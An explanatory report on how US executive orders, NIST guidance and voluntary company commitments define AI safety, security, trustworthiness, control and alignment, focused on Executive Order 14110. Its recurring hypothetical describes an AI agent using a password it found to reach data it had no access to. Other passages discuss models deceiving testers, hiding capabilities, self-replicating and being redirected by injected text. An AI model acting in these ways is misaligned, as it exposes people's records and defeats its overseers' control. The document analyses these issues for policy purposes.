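# Safety, trustworthiness, control and alignment in US executive orders and AI action plans

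## What the key words mean and what force the documents have

Since October 2023, the White House has issued executive orders, a national security memorandum, guidance to federal agencies, an action plan and, in September 2026, an accord with technology companies, all on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They come from Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump, who disagreed about how much the government should ask of the companies that build the most capable systems. The terms used to discuss the dangers of AI change from one document to the next. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 concerns "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Later texts use "robustness" and "controllable". "Alignment", which many researchers use for whether a system pursues what people intended, is rare in these texts until the 2026 accord.

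A change of wording is sometimes a change of policy, but several of the words overlap so much that officials could swap one for another and still have the same failure in mind. A strong word in a non-binding document may also commit the government to less than a weak word in one that binds every agency.

### One agent and six words

In a hypothetical case, a federal benefits office uses an AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software and carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The office tells the agent to settle 400 claims by Friday. Each claim requires an income check in another department's database, which the agent has no login for. On Wednesday the agent finds an employee's password in a shared folder, logs in with it, and settles all 400 claims correctly. Nobody had written an instruction about passwords, but any supervisor would have forbidden the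 agent to use this one.

Most researchers would treat the episode as a matter of **alignment**. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. The office intended the lawful settlement of claims, and the agent pursued settlement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. One login does not establish a propensity, since the agent may have assumed that a shared folder meant shared permission, which would be a mistake about the facts. It would take repeated trials to tell a propensity from such a mistake.

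Both definitions also leave open whom an agent should be aligned with. The developer, the office, the claimants and the wider public may want different things from the same agent, and Bengio and colleagues allow "aligned" to mean aligned with any of them. A government that called for "aligned" models would have to specify the party before anyone could test for compliance.

**Control** concerns what people can do about the agent, whatever its tendencies. Suppose a supervisor sees the strange login on Wednesday afternoon, orders the agent to stop, and it stops. The office then had a misaligned agent under control. Uuk and colleagues put the relation this way: alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and an unaligned one might still be held in check by safety measures. (The control in question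 is the developer's. A benefits office that bought the agent might have rather less of it.)

They also borrow the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between explicit control, where a system follows direct orders, and intention-based control, where it works out what people probably want and does that. The agent did nothing wrong by the first standard but failed by the second. Developers who want to avoid literal-minded failures have to give a system more latitude to interpret its orders, which makes its behaviour harder to predict, so increasing one kind of control can reduce the other.

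Definitions differ on how bad things must get before people have lost control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Uuk and colleagues require only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour, so an unforeseen login might count as a small instance if it kept happening. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control scenario" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and the benefits office case falls far short of that. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), much of the literature does not define control at all and describes its loss in close relation to misalignment. The same paper argues that AI could cause enough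 disruption for people to lose control, even if no AI system gained control of anything.

Whether the password episode was a failure of **safety** depends on how broadly the word is defined. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, defines a safe system as one that does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. Looking at strangers' income records endangers none of these, and NIST would treat it as a privacy matter. Bengio and colleagues require only that a safe system be unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and most people would count exposed records as harm.

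If the agent instead keeps to the approved route but misreads a decimal point and cuts off several hundred pensions, that is a safety failure without misalignment. If a claimant asks the agent to forge a payslip and it complies, the agent has done what its user intended, but the result is misuse, which safety also covers.

**Security** concerns deliberate interference. Suppose a fraudster hides a line of text in a claim form that instructs the agent to fetch the password. The agent takes the same forbidden route as before, but this time an attacker caused it. This is a failure of AI security in the older sense, because the system did not withstand unauthorised use. In later federal documents, "AI security" also covers protecting the country against attacks that people carry out with AI. The original episode shows how close the two senses are, since the other department suffered a break-in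 even though no one had attacked the agent.

**Robustness** is the word most likely to mislead. NIST, following an international standard, defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". On that wording alone the agent was robust, since it met an obstacle and still completed its task. NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should also minimise potential harm to people. Bengio and colleagues instead define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when someone deliberately tries to make the system act harmfully. The case of the fraudster's hidden text is therefore a failure of both robustness and security, and of safety too if anyone is harmed.

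**Trustworthiness** covers most of these terms. In federal usage, it means a set of properties that justify relying on a system. NIST's version is below.

### Two meanings of "align"

The word "align" appears often in federal documents, nearly always in the administrative sense of one policy, budget or agency agreeing with another. The first paragraph of the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which Trump signed in his first term, describes agencies as recognising the power of AI "in alignment with" an order of the previous year. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses the verb for standards, risk metrics and guidelines. It comes closest to the researchers' sense where it says that responsible practices can help align decisions about the design and use of AI with intended aims and values, but the things being aligned there are still human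 decisions.

One use of "alignment" falls between the two meanings. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, proposes that the government evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". This is a property of a model, but it concerns whose opinions the model repeats, and the government regards a high score as a fault. Anyone counting uses of the word would have to classify this one by hand. "Control" needs the same care, because federal texts often mention export controls and the internal controls that auditors check.

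### What each kind of document can require

The documents in this history take five forms, and they differ more in force than their similar language suggests.

| Document | Who has to act on it | What it can require | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Federal agencies; private parties only where the president has legal power over them | Rules, reports, tests, deadlines | A president revokes it, Congress overrides it, or a court blocks it |
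| National security memorandum | Chiefly defence, intelligence and other security agencies | The same kinds of task | As for an executive order |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies; companies indirectly, when they sell to the government | Conditions on buying and using AI | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdraws or replaces it |
| Action plan | Nobody, by itself | Nothing until an agency or a further order takes up a recommendation | A new plan replaces it, or officials let it lapse |
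| Voluntary accord | The companies that sign | What they promised, usually without a penalty | A company stops complying, or a law takes its place |

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. This requirement is seldom a problem for instructions to agencies, but a president who wants to make a private AI developer do something normally needs a statute that authorises it. A court reviewing such an order will usually begin with a three-part test from a 1952 Supreme Court case. Under that test, the president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when he acts against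 its will.

Orders can also be short-lived. A later president can generally revoke any of them, and Congress can nullify the effect of one that rests on delegated power. In the most relevant example, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Revocation removes the instruction but does not in itself erase what agencies have already done under it, so a guideline or a testing office can outlast the order that produced it.

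The difference between a national security memorandum and an executive order is "more a matter of form than of substance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014). Both direct officials, and both need a valid source of power. The form has some effect on publication. The law requires most executive orders to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Richards cites a commentator who thinks a president can avoid that duty by giving a directive another name. Neither form expires when a president leaves office. Directives with ongoing effect stay in force until a president amends, repeals or replaces them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives*.

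OMB memoranda often shape agency practice more than executive orders do, though they get less attention. OMB is the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, and presidents commonly have it turn their principles into instructions for daily practice. Trump did this in Executive Order 13960, which left OMB to issue guidance on how agencies would apply his principles. Through the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress also requires OMB to issue guidance on AI, so a new administration can rewrite the guidance but cannot drop it.

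The action plan of July 2025 consists largely of lists of proposals labelled "Recommended Policy Actions". An agency that ignored one of these proposals would break no law, though its head might have to answer to the president. A plan is therefore better evidence of what an administration wants than of what anyone must do. A voluntary accord does not bind agencies either. The September 2026 accord is a single page that leaves the companies to police themselves, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

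### How "trustworthy" became the federal word

Federal documents used "trustworthy" well before Biden's order, and they treated trustworthiness primarily as a condition for using more AI. Trump signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", on 3 December 2020. The word "trustworthy" occurs only in the order's title. The body refers instead to "public trust" and says that the adoption and acceptance of AI will depend on it. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020), a statement published with the order, also paired public trust with the delivery of services.

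Under the order's nine principles, agencies are to use AI in ways that are lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. The monitoring principle includes something close to control. Agencies must test their applications regularly, and they should keep mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any that perform inconsistently with their intended use. The benefits office, for example, should be able to switch off its agent. The order uses "shall" for the testing but only "should" for these mechanisms. Agencies also had to inventory their AI every year and correct or retire whatever did not comply.

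These duties applied to agencies as users of AI, not to developers. Trump's order exempted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which had their own principles, as well as AI research and the AI inside ordinary commercial products. Under a closing clause that is standard in such orders, nobody can sue the government to enforce the order. But Congress gave the principles some protection that most orders lack by telling OMB, in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, to consider them when it writes its guidance on AI.

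NIST turned the word into a list. Congress had asked for a risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023 after workshops, two drafts and public comment. Any organisation may use the framework and none has to. NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable, meaning that the system meets the requirements of its intended use and goes on doing so (accuracy and robustness belong here)
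- safe
- secure and resilient, which covers both keeping attackers out and recovering from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how a system reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them. NIST expects trade-offs, for instance between privacy and accuracy, and leaves each organisation to settle them and to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The framework is voluntary, so its recommendations are only advice, but one is firmly worded: where a system presents unacceptable risk, including catastrophic risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk.

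The list has no entry for alignment or control. The ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function appears only as one of several practical approaches to safety, alongside simulation and monitoring. Arguably, this gap does not matter, because the consequences of misalignment would fall under other headings on the list. The agent with the borrowed password, for example, fails on privacy and probably on accountability, and NIST holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

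That answer works once somebody has found the login. An evaluator who tried the agent on fifty sample claims, with proper access to the database, would have seen a perfect score, because the agent had no reason to take the shortcut in the test. A worse problem is an agent that behaves well because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which has made reliable testing before release harder. However, Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and judged that the evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, though they add that this finding is very sensitive to how it is measured. Models have advanced a good deal since then. The omission looks like a real weakness for agents, but a small one for the kind of system many agencies had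 in 2023, which sorted documents or predicted a number and could not search for passwords.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the framework's vocabulary to companies six months after the framework appeared. It sets out eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to on 21 July 2023. The commitments are grouped under "safety", "security" and "trust", and each heading has a narrower meaning than the word suggests.

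Safety meant testing before release. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. Security meant protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Trust covered the remaining promises: marking AI-generated images and sound, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, researching bias and privacy, and, though it is not a precaution, building AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

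Alignment is missing here too, but the red-teaming commitment comes closer to it than anything in the NIST list. Companies were to give significant attention to whether models could copy themselves, and to the effects of models using tools or controlling physical systems. They also promised research on interpretability and on robustness "against misuse", which leaves out models that go wrong without a bad actor.

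Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to future models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A note by the law firm Jones Day, *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), called them non-binding. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), pointed out that they did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

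In under three years, the word had moved from agencies that use AI to any organisation that chose to adopt a framework, and then to the few companies developing frontier AI. None of the three texts could compel a developer to do anything. The White House was already preparing an executive order when it announced the commitments. By July 2024, when Apple joined the 15 earlier signatories, the White House was describing Executive Order 14110 as built on those commitments.

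## October 2023: Executive Order 14110 and "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about three months after the first seven companies made their promises at the White House. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has 13 sections and almost 20,000 words, most of which direct federal agencies to write reports and draft guidelines by set deadlines. Section 4.2 instead directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on the largest models they were training, so the government could now compel developers to disclose information.

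### Three adjectives without definitions

Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, including "omics" and "self-healing network", but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". Readers have to infer what those words mean from section 2(a), the first of the order's eight principles, and from the tasks under each later heading.

Section 2(a) treats safety and security as a single goal. It says testing before use and monitoring afterwards should help ensure that AI systems "function as intended", resist "misuse or dangerous modifications", operate securely and comply with federal law. These requirements address different kinds of failure. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose has not functioned as intended. If it helps a poisoner choose a dose, someone has misused it. Retraining the chatbot to remove its refusals would be a dangerous modification.

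"Function as intended" is the closest the order comes to describing alignment in plain words, but it leaves open whose intentions count. Whether the benefits agent that borrowed a password functioned as intended depends on whether the office intended only that the claims be settled, or also intended everything a supervisor would have insisted on. Engineers also use the phrase for machines such as lifts and toasters, and an agency could satisfy it with an ordinary accuracy test without examining how a system reached its results.

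Two other passages in the order assume that AI systems pursue human purposes. Section 1 says that AI "reflects the principles" of its makers, users and training data. The definition of AI, which Biden's staff took from an existing statute, describes a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". In *On the Executive Order*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether a system that generates its own objectives would count as AI at all. He also wrote that he would worry a lot less if he could rely on the sentence about principles. The definition probably excluded nothing in practice, since developers choose the training objective of every large model. But both passages assume that a trained system ends up with the objectives people chose, and alignment researchers are trying to find out whether that is true.

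The order does not match the harms it lists to the words "safe," "secure" and "trustworthy." Its section headings indicate much of the matching, and the table below adds the rest.

| Word | Main sections | Harms | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.2 and 8 | Unreliable systems, clinical errors, unsafe uses in transport | The health department sets up a programme to record clinical errors that result from AI |
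| Secure | 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; failures of critical infrastructure; theft of model weights | Laboratories with federal life-science funding buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders |
| Trustworthy | 6 to 9 | Discrimination in hiring, housing and sentencing; fraud; surveillance at work; loss of privacy | The housing department issues guidance on software that screens tenants |

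The last row is partly an inference, because no section has "trustworthy" in its heading. It is based on NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics, which includes fairness and privacy, and on section 2(d), which makes protection against discrimination a condition for Americans to "trust AI". The order does not use "trustworthy" consistently. Safety and security are parts of trustworthiness in NIST's framework, but the order's title lists them alongside it. Section 5.2 also lists fairness and privacy separately, in its call for systems that are "safe, responsible, fair, privacy-protecting, and trustworthy", so it is unclear what "trustworthy" adds.

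The boundaries between the rows are also loose. The order treats both a hospital's biased triage software and a model that helps someone make a pathogen as safety problems. The health department's "AI safety program" must record harms that include those that come "through bias or discrimination". Section 4, on safety and security, covers faked images and child sexual abuse material, although most people would consider them fraud or abuse.

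The order would have affected the benefits office mainly through section 7, on civil rights, which requires the health department to publish a plan for automated systems in public benefits. The plan has to include regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. These useful forms of human control over decisions would catch an agent that wrongly cut off a pension, but not one that used a stolen login to settle every claim correctly.

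### The dual-use foundation model

For the most capable systems, the order created a category of its own, the "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is an older term for technology with both peaceful and dangerous applications. To qualify, a model has to meet these conditions:

- **Its training data are broad.** It also "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without people labelling examples for it. "Generally" makes this a typical feature and not a requirement.
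- **It has at least tens of billions of parameters**, the numbers that training adjusts.
- **It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.** A system that only reads X-rays would fail here.
- **It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk** to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

Mowshowitz thought the definition was mostly excellent but disliked its fixed minimum size. He took "tens of billions" of parameters to mean 20 billion or more. He expected that a 13-billion-parameter model might one day be dangerous enough to qualify, and wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models developers would now build to stay below the threshold.

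The words about easy modification matter because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with access to the weights can often train the refusals away for a few hundred dollars. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained this in an annotated copy of the order, CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). For the same reason, the definition includes models that reach users with technical safeguards in place. A model that its developer has trained never to help with a weapon therefore still qualifies if it has the knowledge and someone could easily bring it out.

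The order gives three examples of the dangerous tasks, and the words "such as by" show that the list is open:

1. substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

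The weapons and cyberattack examples need a person with bad intentions, but the evasion example may not. Its wording leaves open who does the evading, so it might arguably cover a fraud ring that used a model to hide money from regulators, but the phrase's history suggests that it refers to the model itself. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had listed four capabilities that might make a model dangerous enough to regulate. The last was "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The other three were weapons design by non-experts, offensive cyber capability and personalised disinformation. Only disinformation is missing from the order's definition. The paper had 24 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The resemblance doesn't prove that officials copied the paper, but it is hard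 to believe that the two lists are unrelated.

### A misalignment worry stated as a capability

A footnote in the same paper says that controlling future systems could be extremely difficult if they develop both "the ability and the propensity" to deceive their users. The order's definition includes the ability to deceive but leaves out the propensity.

Treating deception as an ability rather than a propensity made the worry much easier to write into a rule. Measuring a propensity takes many trials in conditions that the model does not recognise as a test. An evaluator can measure the ability by giving the model a job that it can finish only by hiding something from a human monitor, and counting how often the monitor notices. Nobody has to settle what the model is trying to achieve or whose intentions it ought to follow. The same reporting rule can then cover deception, bioweapons and hacking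 as dangerous tasks at which a model might perform well.

The change also moved the boundary of the category, which includes a model that could deceive its overseers even if it never does. This example does not cover a model that openly disregards instructions, however often it does so. The benefits agent therefore falls outside the example, because it did nothing to conceal its login.

Poor test results are also much harder to interpret for deception than for the other examples. A model that does badly on a test of weapons knowledge probably lacks the knowledge, but one that scores poorly on a test of deception may be skilled enough to hide its ability. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised this problem the day after the signing, in Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*. He wrote that a system clever enough to deceive people in ordinary use may also be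 clever enough to deceive its testers. He also noted that the order contains much less about this risk than about weapons or cyberattacks, and doubted how much federal action could help.

The drafters could have used the researchers' term, "alignment". Anderljung and colleagues had recommended that developers "adopt state-of-the-art alignment techniques" to guard against deceptive models, and that risk assessments cover controllability as well as dangerous capabilities. The order includes a list of capabilities close to theirs but has no counterpart to their advice on alignment.

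### Red-teaming and "undesirable system behaviors"

The order's definition of AI red-teaming comes closer to covering misalignment than its definition of a dual-use model does. It defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws in a system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. These flaws can include harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, or risks associated with misuse.

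That list names misuse separately, so the phrase about behaviours must cover a system that does what nobody asked for or wanted. A red team that gave the benefits agent a locked database and a carelessly stored password, and watched it log in, would have found an unforeseen and undesirable behaviour in the order's sense. The phrase is broad enough to include a chatbot's rudeness too, and again the order does not specify to whom the behaviour must be undesirable.

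NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. In the meantime, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done in four areas:

- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of ways to exploit them
- use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation

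The test areas of tools and self-replication carry over from the July commitments, and both concern whether people could stop a system that went wrong. Deception is not on the list, so for the first months the order named evasion of oversight as a reason to watch a model but did not require companies to report test results for it.

The order did not clearly require companies to run any tests, though much of the early coverage suggested that it did. Lee wrote that developers of models well beyond GPT-4 would have to conduct red-team tests and report the results. Mowshowitz summed up the rule as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us what you did". Mowshowitz's summary is closer to the text. Section 4.2 requires companies to provide results, and for the interim period it refers to any testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had done none would have had little to send.

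### The duty to report

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. The companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, their red-team results, and any steps they had taken to improve those results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

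The order did not require permission to train or release a model. Scharre pointed out that it did not address what would happen if officials judged the precautions in a company's report inadequate. It also did not specify a penalty for failing to report. According to Stout (2023), in *Biden’s AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner*, any punishment would have had to come from the underlying statutes. The main one, the Defense Production Act, provides for fines of up to $10,000 and a year in prison for refusing the government's production orders.

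That act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. Presidents had already stretched it to cover other needs. Trump used it in 2020 to obtain masks and ventilators, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up baby formula production. For AI, Commerce relied on a narrower power in the act, which allows it to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

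This legal basis probably influenced the wording. Section 4.2 is headed "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", and its stated purpose is the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Commerce explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military equipment would want to build these models into their products, which might then "operate in unpredictable or unreliable ways" and cause fatal accidents, so the government needed to know how companies had trained and tested the models. This argument covers much of what a researcher would call misalignment, but as a defect in a defence supplier's product. Self-replication appears in the part of the rule on foreign adversaries and non-state actors, as if the danger lay mainly in who might use it.

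Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies on 26 January 2024, just before its deadline. The proposed rule followed in September and would have replaced the single survey with quarterly notices covering companies' plans for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to reply. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and two months later Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which it was based.

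### The thresholds, with two worked examples

The definition of a dual-use model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before it is trained. The order therefore had Commerce set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied temporary ones until it did. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines.

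An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The limit for models is a total over the whole training run and not a speed, a distinction that some news reports missed. Researchers usually estimate the total this way:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Commerce's proposed rule also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to six.

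Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24

This is about a sixteenth of the general threshold, so the developer does not have to report the model, even though 70 billion parameters easily meets the size condition in the definition. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, the developer would have to train it on nearly 240 trillion tokens.

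A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes out differently:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This developer has to report. If it trained on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and it would not have to report, though the model would be little different. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to whether a developer must report. One news summary, *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, equated the threshold with roughly 1 trillion parameters, which is right only if the developer trains on about 17 trillion tokens.

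The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A model with 10 billion parameters would pass it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Tim Fist, also writing in the annotated copy from CNAS, thought the lower threshold was sensible because narrow biological models were a fairly clear way for someone to cause great harm soon. But a narrow model of that size was neither general nor large enough to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, so the temporary threshold covered models that the definition excluded. Commerce later proposed covering biological models in a separate survey.

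Fist also calculated that the cluster limit corresponded to about 50,000 of the best chips of the time, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in around 40 days at a typical 30 per cent utilisation. A developer with fewer chips could train the same model more slowly. An American developer would still have had to report the model, but the order required reports on foreign customers of American cloud companies only when both the model and the cluster were large. A foreign developer willing to train more slowly could therefore avoid being reported.

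### Every use of "align"

The full text of the order contains the verb "align" three times. "Alignment", "aligned" and "misaligned" do not occur.

The order uses "align" in the administrative sense in sections 8(c) and 10.1(d). Section 8(c) has a transport council support trials of AI as they "align with policy priorities" of the Department of Transportation. Section 10.1(d) requires OMB to ensure that agencies' contracts for AI "align with the guidance" it would issue on agencies' own use of the technology.

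Section 8(d) directs the Department of Education to produce a toolkit for schools that covers, among other things, designing AI systems to "align with privacy-related laws and regulations". Here "align" applies to an AI system, as it does when researchers use the word, but it means "comply with". The standard is a body of law, and a vendor could meet it by deleting pupils' records on time.

The government was concerned about misalignment, but the order expressed this in terms that a word search would miss: the evasion of human control, undesirable system behaviours, self-replication and, less directly, functioning as intended. However, none of these phrases tasked any agency with finding out whether a model's goals match anyone's intentions.

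### Were the risks speculative?

The first critics objected mainly to the order's breadth and the evidence behind it. Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, called the evasion example a catch-all that could cover many general-purpose models. He thought the administration had focused too much on hypothetical risks and too little on AI's benefits, and warned that the cost of reporting would discourage open-source developers. Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* compared the mood to early fears about microprocessors and databases, and argued that it is disastrous to govern innovation through orders that each new president reverses.

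Scharre, though sympathetic to the order, conceded part of this. He described all three of its examples as "somewhat speculative", but added that the best models of the day showed early signs of such abilities. His colleague Caleb Withers replied to the sceptics that much of the dispute over regulation depends on how soon people expect serious threats, which is hard to predict. He argued that better tests and shared information would allow a proportionate response when the time came. An article in Lawfare made the same point about AI risk in general, arguing that regulators need not wait until someone has quantified a danger exactly.

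Withers is more persuasive here, mainly because the order required so little. A duty to report is a reasonable response to an uncertain risk, since the reports would help officials find out whether the risk is real. Banning or licensing models on the same evidence would have been harder to justify. Stout's fear that ordinary software might count as dual-use is also hard to reconcile with the text, which requires tens of billions of parameters and, for the time being, more computing power than any known model had used. Stout's complaint about vagueness is stronger. The evasion example doesn't specify how much deception counts, who must be deceived, or in what circumstances, so a company could not have learned from the order whether its model qualified.

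Mowshowitz, by contrast, regretted that the order's statement of purpose mentions threats to national security but not the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. He still thought people with that fear should be glad of the order overall.

### Were the thresholds arbitrary?

Lee called the threshold of 10^26 operations "arbitrary", and in one sense nobody disputed it, because no experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act. Scharre estimated from leaked information that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it above the European threshold and well below the American one. US officials wanted to cover the next generation of models and leave out existing ones. Scharre reported that the computation used for large models was doubling roughly every ten months, a pace that would close the fivefold gap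 between GPT-4 and the American threshold in about two years.

The dispute grew in 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill that used the same computing threshold but imposed stricter duties. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* collected the main positions. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model that large, and objected to limits on how much mathematics people may do. His objection doesn't apply to Biden's order, under which a company training such a model would only have had to file a report. The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised a more serious objection, that there was "no clear scientific support" for using computation as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face added that the measure was already becoming outdated, because developers were making smaller models more capable,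 and that widely used products could do great harm without coming near the threshold.

Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated much of this. Hooker was one of the paper's 24 authors, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. They had suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a simple rule, for largely practical reasons. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, others can reproduce the calculation, and anyone who can afford that much computation can afford to comply. They also noted that better algorithms would make models below any fixed threshold steadily more capable, and that someone could take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. They suggested lowering the threshold over time. The order contained a weaker remedy, which required Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Commerce's 2024 proposal did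 not change the figure for models.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, defended the threshold in the same ABC News article. He said it was generally agreed to be the best measure available, and that its flaws were a poor argument for doing nothing. Another defender, quoted in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, called the threshold the light-touch option, arguing that the government cannot regulate one use at a time because new abilities in general-purpose models are too hard to predict.

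The 10^26-operation threshold was an arbitrary measure of danger. It was still a defensible way in 2023 to decide which few companies should answer a questionnaire, though it was bound to get worse. It was also poorly suited to concerns about deception, because the amount of computation used to train a model helps predict how capable it will be but is almost no guide to whether it will do as people intend. Later proposals replaced the threshold in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for regulating large developers instead of particular models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) favored the benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order, which tests directly for dangerous capability, as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order had provided.

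## October 2024: the national security memorandum on AI

Executive Order 14110 left military and intelligence uses of AI to a later document, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, fulfils section 4.8 of the order. That section required officials to draft a memorandum on how security agencies should adopt AI and how adversaries might use it, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

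### Why national security had separate rules

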